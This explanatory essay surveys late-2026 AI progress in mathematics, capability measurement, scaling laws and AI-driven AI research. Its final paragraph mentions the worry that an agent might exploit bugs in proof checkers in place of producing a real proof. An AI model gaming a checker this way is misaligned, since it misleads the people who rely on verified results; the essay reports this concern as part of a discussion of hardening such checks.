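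### OpenAI's October 2026 batch

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, with solutions or partial results for 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*. The model therefore solved or partly solved about 9 per cent of the problems. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 per cent, so the claimed full solutions cover roughly 6 per cent of all the problems the model was given.

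A human mathematician who failed at 94 per cent of the problems they took up might still have an excellent career, since other people had already failed to solve these problems. But no mathematician could attempt 4,000 of them. The model used on average about as much computing per result as ChatGPT Pro does in three hours of thinking, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same as the successful ones, the true price is nearly eleven times higher, about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. This is still little for work that often takes a researcher months.

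Any such estimate should include the failures. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, which had cost less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. OpenAI gave that number in its October release, but included the prompts for only ten of the results. Outsiders also can't tell how OpenAI chose the problems, and a different selection could have given a very different success rate.

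OpenAI withdrew three of the batch's manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. One should expect a single mistake to undo several results when a model builds on its own work. The batch's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any procedure can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, rests on two of its other new results. If three linked results each had an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86 per cent.

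About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did. A computer check makes an error in the logic very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the code states the paper's theorem. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and a careless version that allows zero is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and in some cases the code proves an intermediate result instead.

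For other papers, the check is very strong. The zeta function paper proves that the function has no zeros in a region nobody had been able to exclude before. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function, so a person can read it and see what the computer has verified. AI then proved the full Riemann hypothesis in November, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's statement of full confidence in that proof.

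A large number of results does not necessarily have a large effect on the world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he knew of no direct practical implications of any result in the batch, but in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) he has no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once mathematicians understood them. People need far longer than three hours to understand each of the 372 results.

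### Which tasks meet the condition

Weak or uneven intelligence can achieve the most where answers can be checked, failures have minor consequences, and the work divides into parts that agents can attempt separately. Much of programming meets these conditions, because tests can reject bad code within seconds. So does the search for faster algorithms or for software flaws to repair. The search for new drugs meets them partly. A program can propose thousands of molecules and a laboratory can screen them, but the last check is a clinical trial, which takes years and can hurt people when it fails. Governing a country doesn't meet them at all, because nobody can test hundreds of constitutions on it and keep the best.

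Some harmful tasks, such as fraud and breaking into computers, fit the condition very well. A fraudster can send a million messages, and if one in 10,000 succeeds there are a hundred victims. The condition concerns only the burden on the person making the attempts, and criminals leave most of the burden of their failures to other people. An intruder also needs only one weak point in a computer, while the defender has to find and close them all. But defenders can run the same search first, with full access to their own code. Building a weapon fits the condition less well than fraud does, because physical tests are slow and dangerous, and a single failure may alert the police.

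People disagree about how much of the world's work meets the condition. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, allowed that the system behind the October results might be a step toward AGI, but thought it could equally be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that doesn't generalize beyond areas where a computer can verify the answers. In a 2025 interview with Scientific American, OpenAI's own researchers acknowledged that the broader tasks people associate with AGI would be more loosely specified and harder to judge. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Willison (2025) quotes, listed unclear rewards, long-term planning and consistency among the obstacles to autonomous mathematical research, and thought the same obstacles kept AI from doing many other jobs.

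Litt's own field has since changed, partly because AI made proofs less work to check. In February, OpenAI still needed experts to determine which of ten proofs were right. By November, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gave instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can use to verify their own papers in Lean. Other tasks that are hard to check today may therefore become easier to check. But this worked because mathematicians already agreed on what a correct proof is. People have no such agreement about what makes a good school or a just criminal sentence, and a better checking program would not create it.

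People will also use LLMs for work that doesn't meet the condition. Bengio and colleagues expect that as AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies may have to cut back on expensive human verification or lose to rivals that do. The copies, the speed and the billion users would then still multiply everything the models produce, including mistakes.

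## How fast are capabilities rising, and what could speed up or stop the rise?

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes reasoning tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans could solve every puzzle, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

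The argument's second premise is that capability is rising quickly and that nobody knows of anything that would stop it at human level. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence of a quick rise on one kind of task, but it measures the speed of that rise poorly. The same model gained 30 points when the software around it changed, and once a model has scored 100 per cent, the test can't measure its further progress.

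### Test scores

Even a large improvement in a model hardly changes its test score if it still fails nearly every question or already passed nearly all of them. Between those extremes, a modest improvement can raise the score a lot. Part of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore come from how hard its puzzles happened to be.

Epoch AI's index reduces this problem by combining dozens of tests, so that harder tests can measure progress once models master the easier ones. But its units depend on a formula. Statistical models of tests commonly convert a chance of success p into ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, a rival whose chance of beating you in a maths test rises from 50 to 73 to 88 per cent gains one unit each time. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) uses these figures to argue that equal steps in such a score need not be equal amounts of ability. Lewis thinks that no measure of AI has units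 that always mean the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature.

That caution applies to Epoch AI's finding that the top score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it compared, mainly in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It did not speed up on the fourth, which came from WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Lewis would not take the agreement between the other three measures as confirmation. Developers train models for the sort of task that tests contain, which can make several scores speed up together.

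### The length of task an agent can finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation nonprofit updates as new models appear, uses a more intuitive unit: the time a human expert takes to do a task. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much sooner than a person would. Most of the tasks involve software, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of all the jobs that take people 12 hours.

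The estimate comes from fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k]

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at a three-hour task. The task has to be shorter than about seven minutes for that chance to reach 99 per cent. A model with a long horizon can therefore still be unreliable on quite short tasks.

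*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

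She also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had already acknowledged that its tests contained few tasks that the newest models could not do. When a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its ability ends. Projections from 12 hours in February soon diverge, reaching about 32 hours by early December if the figure doubles every seven months and about 68 if it doubles every four.

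In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models did worse at tasks requiring judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people do.

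The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

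Doublings may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, and some of the early progress was easier than it looked. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more regularly with task length, so the finding gives little reason to discount the more recent doublings.

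Test tasks also have more clearly defined endings than most work. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

### Prediction loss and scaling laws

Loss, the measure of how badly a network predicts text, has no maximum score and doesn't depend on anybody's choice of tasks. It also falls in a regular way as developers use more computing. A scaling law describes the fall, and its usual form is a power law:

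L = E + k × C^(−a)

L is the loss, C is the computing used in pre-training, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to data. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The fits in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) imply that a is about 0.15 if developers divide the computing well between a larger network and more text. Ten times the computing then removes about 29 per cent of the gap between the loss and its floor. Halving the gap takes about a hundred times the computing, and halving it again takes about a hundred times more than that.

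Even if computing power grows tenfold at regular intervals, the loss should fall by less each time. If the gap between the loss and its floor starts at 1, three tenfold increases reduce it by 0.29, 0.21 and 0.15.

Data that OpenAI released in November 2026 showed the reverse. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave the loss of 13 of the company's base models (models before any further training), starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that they had not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right next token (a word or piece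 of a word) rose by about 2 per cent a year before February 2026 and at a rate of about 17 per cent a year afterwards. On the fitted lines, models improved as much in five and a half months of 2026 as in the previous three and a quarter years.

The factor of seven is large in good part because progress was weak in the years before it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had a loss close to that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research and unused computing within a few months. If that is right, progress should slow as OpenAI uses up the backlog.

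The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz mentions, worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample was small, and its models have not all split text into tokens in the same way. The sample was also all code, and a company can improve its models' predictions of code by putting more code in the training text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, lists the mix of training text among the things laboratories adjust, but he still takes the data as evidence that pre-training has not levelled off. That conclusion seems safe. Anthropic's own curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also falls over time.

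Pre-training loss doesn't measure what models learn after pre-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how fast reasoning models improve on Epoch's index when the loss of their base models stays the same. For models whose weights anyone can download, the rate was about 52 per cent of the overall pace, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent.

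Loss can also improve without a matching gain in measured capability, since the sudden drop in loss has no corresponding jump in METR's and Epoch's indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use a long answer. A model that predicts text better may gain less than expected if it reasons less effectively over many tokens. Until somebody tests this, the sevenfold figure is best read as a speed-up in pre-training at one company, not as a sevenfold speed-up in capability.

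### AI that does AI research

Capabilities would rise faster if AI took over part of the work of improving AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Some feedback of this kind has already begun, but writers differ on how strong it must be to count as recursive self-improvement. In a note on the paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR (2026) lists some who apply the term to any feedback and others who reserve it for growth that keeps getting faster or needs no people.

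Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest went at its old speed, the work would take 74 per cent as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come from AI also helping with the work that people lead, or from using the time saved to do more research.

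OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October, agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

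These results suggest a 50 per cent horizon of a little under three hours on real research work, far below projections based on software tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at 80 per cent success, projections that convert Epoch's index into METR's horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

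The comparison is a strong reason not to read a test horizon as the length of a job that a company can hand over, but it is weaker evidence about the speed of progress. Researchers choose what to give the agents and will probably give them messier work as they improve, which holds down the success rate. Even so, the rate doubled in seven months, from 23 to 46 per cent. If success follows the curve given earlier with k equal to 1, this means that the horizon nearly tripled.

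METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

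The doubling is easier to accept than the claim that AI research assistance was its main cause. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that the pace of OpenAI's models doubled similarly in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, so it may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later. If AI research assistance were the main cause, one might expect a second doubling on top of the first, but no laboratory has clearly had two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the first half of 2026, also thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

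Measures of productivity inside the laboratories don't settle how fast capabilities are rising. Anthropic reported that staff merged eight times as much code per day as before, and METR argued in one note that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive. But in a July note, METR (2026) cautioned that lines of code are hard to convert into research progress. In the same note, it mentioned a survey in which four of 18 respondents thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

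### When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

Let A be the research output of AI and R the research effort that goes into improving it. A simple model of progress is:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R

The left-hand side is how fast A grows. The exponent b describes how much harder each further percentage improvement becomes as AI gets better. If b is zero, a given effort always produces the same percentage improvement.

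If AI does all the research, R is A itself. The growth rate of A, which is dA/dt divided by A, is then A^(1−b). Doubling A multiplies this rate by 2^(1−b), so each doubling takes 2^(b−1) times as long as the last. Starting from a first doubling of 12 months, the model gives:

| b | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
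| 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

When b is 2, AI still improves itself, but an eightfold increase takes seven years. When b is 0.5, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into the first 41 months. That is physically impossible, so something outside the equation would have to slow the growth. Whether that would happen after three doublings or after thirty matters far more than the infinity, but the equation doesn't show which.

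If output has grown at a steady percentage rate, one can estimate b from history by counting how many times research effort doubled for each doubling of output. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) used this approach and got about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. So values above and below 1 are both realistic, and it would be a mistake to apply one field's figure to another.

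Better LLM algorithms let the same chips do more work. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.5 times a year, so b is below 1 if research effort was growing less than about 2.8-fold a year, and above 1 if it was growing faster. Which of these is true depends on what counts as effort. Few research staffs have nearly tripled every year, but the computing that researchers use for experiments has grown much faster than their numbers.

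The eight-month figure is also uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's published methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or doubled every 13 months. Better text helps self-improvement only if AI can find, filter or write it as well as people have.

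However, their models were small, and some methods work much better in large ones. This dependence on scale is also an objection to fast self-improvement. If past methods helped partly because computing power was growing, equally good ideas would bring less progress with a fixed number of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that computing power grows too little in that time to distort the figure much. He asks them to publish the data that would test this.

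### Whether computing limits the loop

AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking, so R may not grow in step with A. Suppose R is A^s × K^(1−s), where K is the computing for experiments and s, between 0 and 1, is the weight of thinking in research. If K stays fixed, each doubling takes 2^(b−s) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if b is less than s. If b and s are both 0.5, the doublings that took 12, 8.5 and 6 months would take 12 months each, which is ordinary exponential growth.

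Even this formula is optimistic if thinking can't replace experiments beyond a certain point, because additional researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, researchers and computing are good substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop the loop. In a second model, which allows for experiments having to be as large as the leading AI models of the day, they are poor substitutes, so a shortage would stop it. Data on four companies over ten years isn't enough to show which model is right.

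METR's note on the economics of self-improvement lists other ways an acceleration could fade. For instance, data could run short, or AI could be better at improving algorithms than at the rest of research. The note's two authors don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The part of their economic model they consider most uncertain is the link between more capable AI and faster algorithmic progress, which would have to be strong for self-improvement to carry capability far beyond its present trend.

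### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Ilya Sutskever compared the internet's text to a fossil fuel in December 2024, because there is only one internet and developers had used much of it. Two months later GPT-4.5, a very large model, seemed to confirm the worry. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how it disappointed people and increased scepticism about scaling inside AI companies. A year later pre-training was improving again. Patel and Han found that better data selection did more than better model designs, which helps to explain why the supply of text matters less than it seems. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also lets models produce their own practice material, though this helps much less with work that no program can check.

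Computing is a firmer limit. Transformer reports that earlier GPT generations were each roughly 100 times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 broke the pattern. Systems that companies could run by about 2028 to 2030 would draw around two gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, and might provide 900 times as much computing for pre-training as GPT-4 used. By the scaling law above, that would remove about 64 per cent of the gap between GPT-4's loss and the floor. Removing the same share of the remaining gap would take another 900-fold increase, and there isn't enough money or electricity for that. Growth in computing should therefore slow in the 2030s unless AI revenue becomes enormous. More efficient methods can make up for some of this slowdown, and a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks efficiency already accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI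 research.

A similar limit may apply sooner to reinforcement learning. Popst, in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that the recent acceleration is temporary because laboratories are scaling up expensive methods from a very low base. If such training takes 1 per cent of a company's computing, the company can increase it fiftyfold by shifting computing from other work. Once it takes half, it can only double. The rapid gains since 2024 fit this explanation about as well as they fit a lasting acceleration. The two will be easier to tell apart once reinforcement learning uses as much computing as pre-training.

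Other critics blame the method itself. Sutskever, who thinks that models generalise worse than people, said in 2025 that the field needed new research ideas as well as more scale. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has long argued that text prediction cannot lead to human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of what people learn from the physical world. He also argues that errors accumulate over the tokens of a long answer, much as they do over the steps of an agent's long task.

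The argument about errors holds only if mistakes go uncorrected, and the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that they can be corrected. ARC-AGI-3 is also some evidence against the claim that models can't handle unfamiliar problems, although a program can check whether its puzzles have been solved. METR's November results fit weak generalisation better. None of the evaluations that models designed was useful, but at least some should have been if what models learn from coding and mathematics carried over fully to other work. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as saying he isn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

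Tests that have run out of hard questions can make progress look slower than it is, because scores stop rising once they reach the maximum. Such tests are also poor evidence that progress is still fast. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could have been barely ahead of its predecessor or more than ten times ahead.

Developers could also stop on purpose. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hoped the industry would slow down. He has since proposed that companies agree not to push loss below certain levels until they can monitor their models better. Ivanov's estimate implies that capping loss alone would at most halve the pace, if his results hold for the leading closed models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports such a limit as one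 measure among others, but warns that developers could get round it. For example, a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would stay above the limit.

### Is there a known stop at human level?

Models have already passed human level on tasks whose answers can be checked. They have proved theorems that the best mathematicians could not, after training that rewarded correct answers whether or not a person had found them first. The remaining limits on these tasks are the cost of computing and the difficulty of the problems. Neither is particularly tied to human ability, so it would be a coincidence if they stopped progress at human level.

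The premise has much less support for work that depends on judgement. A model learns such work mainly from examples people have written and from people's opinions of its answers. If its graders can't tell when a research plan is better than their own, training can't reliably reward such a plan. This could hold models near human level, and METR's results are what we would expect if it does. But we would expect the same results if models were only a year or two behind on these tasks, as they once were in mathematics.

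A laboratory could reward a model when its research plans succeed, rather than when they look good to a grader. Feedback on each plan would take months and use a great deal of computing. Models that accurately predict the outcomes of experiments could shorten the wait. AI research is probably one of the easier fields in which to try this, because most of its experiments run on computers and produce numerical results. In medicine and government, feedback would have to wait for patient outcomes and elections.

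## What large benefits have language models produced, and what would larger ones need?

A discovery improves lives only after somebody has found it, tested it, made it usable and got people to use it. LLMs have shortened the finding step the most. In mathematics they have also shortened testing, because computers can check proofs. Their most impressive results are in mathematics and the theory of computing, but few people outside those fields have benefited from them yet. Results in medicine and biology could benefit far more people, but the evidence for LLMs' contributions there is weaker.

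### Geometry and the theory of computing

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs out of n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square until one diagonal is also a unit long gives five. For large n, Erdős got many pairs from a grid, and he conjectured that no other arrangement would do much better. The model found arrangements that do much better, and according to The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

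The proof connects discrete geometry with algebraic number theory, two fields that rarely meet. 南 (2026), in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*, a Chinese news article, reports that even a shortened version of the model's reasoning ran to more than 75,000 words. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems and had criticised OpenAI's earlier claims about them, thought the model succeeded because it kept exploring directions that researchers would have judged not worth more time. He also stressed that people took part throughout. So far the proof has benefited geometers. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, describes the questions it raised for them about checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open to everyone.

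A faster way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, sounds much more useful, because computers multiply them constantly, including whenever an LLM runs. The ordinary method for two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same method works on large matrices cut into four blocks, and on each block cut into four more, so the saving compounds and the work grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

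Decades of work had brought the best proven figure down to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, without constructing a method that achieves it. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied one within the month. His building block uses c multiplications of polynomials to get c + 2 results, at the price of making the polynomials slightly longer. Repeating it gives any exponent above

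(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, just below the old record. With c = 100 it is about 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 9/4. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives another account of the argument, which works for every number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

In November OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. The figures below ignore the constant factors that multiply each power.

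| Method or limit | Exponent | n to that power, for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Best before OpenAI's results | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| True value | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| Value many researchers expected | 2 | 0.1 billion |

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, adds that the November paper gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for multiplying two n × n matrices of any size. For n = 10,000 the minimum is 500 million, so no person or machine, however intelligent, will ever beat the ordinary method by more than a factor of 2,000 at that size.

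None of this makes a computer faster today. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are so large that it would be faster only on impossibly large matrices. A more modest result has saved more electricity. It came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which LLMs propose changes to a program and an automatic test keeps the improvements. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres that recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing worldwide. Google could test the rule in a simulator and adopt it without anyone else's agreement, and it was the first to benefit.

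The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP concern what computers cannot do. For a two-by-two matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a matrix with 20 rows, each formula combines about 2.4 quintillion products, differing only in that the determinant subtracts half of them. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in several thousand steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that VP contains the families of formulas that circuits limited to these two operations can compute in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of n, which for a matrix is the number of rows. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such formulas, and the permanent is among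 its hardest members.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI released another later that day, both with Lean code. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic says an internal Claude model found its proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the formal version, while staff helped improve the presentation. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound on the number of steps for a matrix with n rows as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω hides a constant. If that constant is 1, the bound exceeds n³ only for matrices with more than 500 billion rows. The theorem rules out a general shortcut, but it has almost no bearing on the matrices people use.

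The finding mostly interests complexity theorists for now, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. The related question of whether P equals NP has immediate practical consequences, because online encryption relies on some problems being hard to solve but easy to check. Fortnow doesn't think the new proofs come close to settling that question, because ordinary computers may be much more powerful than circuits that only add and multiply.

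People contributed more to another result from the same day. Khanna, Putterman and Song published an algorithm for finding the shortest network that connects a set of points, such as the least cable needed to link every town. Aaronson quotes them as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas and that they then verified and simplified the argument. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the size of the network. The previous best running time was that size times a factor that stays below five for any network that could physically exist, so solving the problem, which had been open for decades, could bring little practical gain.

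### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. Near a trillion about one number in 28 is prime, and a formula called the logarithmic integral predicts how many primes there are up to any given size. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns how far the true count can stray from such a prediction. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, it says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on a single line. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if this is true, the prediction for the primes up to x is wrong by less than

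√x × ln x / (8π)

for every x from 2,657 upwards. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, so the error there is at most about 1.1 million, or 0.003 per cent. People had already counted the primes that far, but no amount of counting could cover every larger number.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with an idea from OpenAI's October batch. He wrote that he had steered the work towards a promising analogy with a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,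 checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a round-up of reactions, cites a contrast between these months of expert guidance and the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's batch. The proof is therefore weaker evidence than the batch of what a model can do alone, but it is stronger evidence of what a model can do with an expert, because nobody could have picked this problem for being easy.

Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that its theorem matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean's standard library. Volunteers then ran the exported proof through several independent checkers.

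One of the checkers was only a few months old. Breitner (2026), who built it, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people had begun to worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an agent try this without being told to, but he built the checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. As models make more of the discoveries, the checks on those discoveries have to work even if a model searches for their weaknesses.

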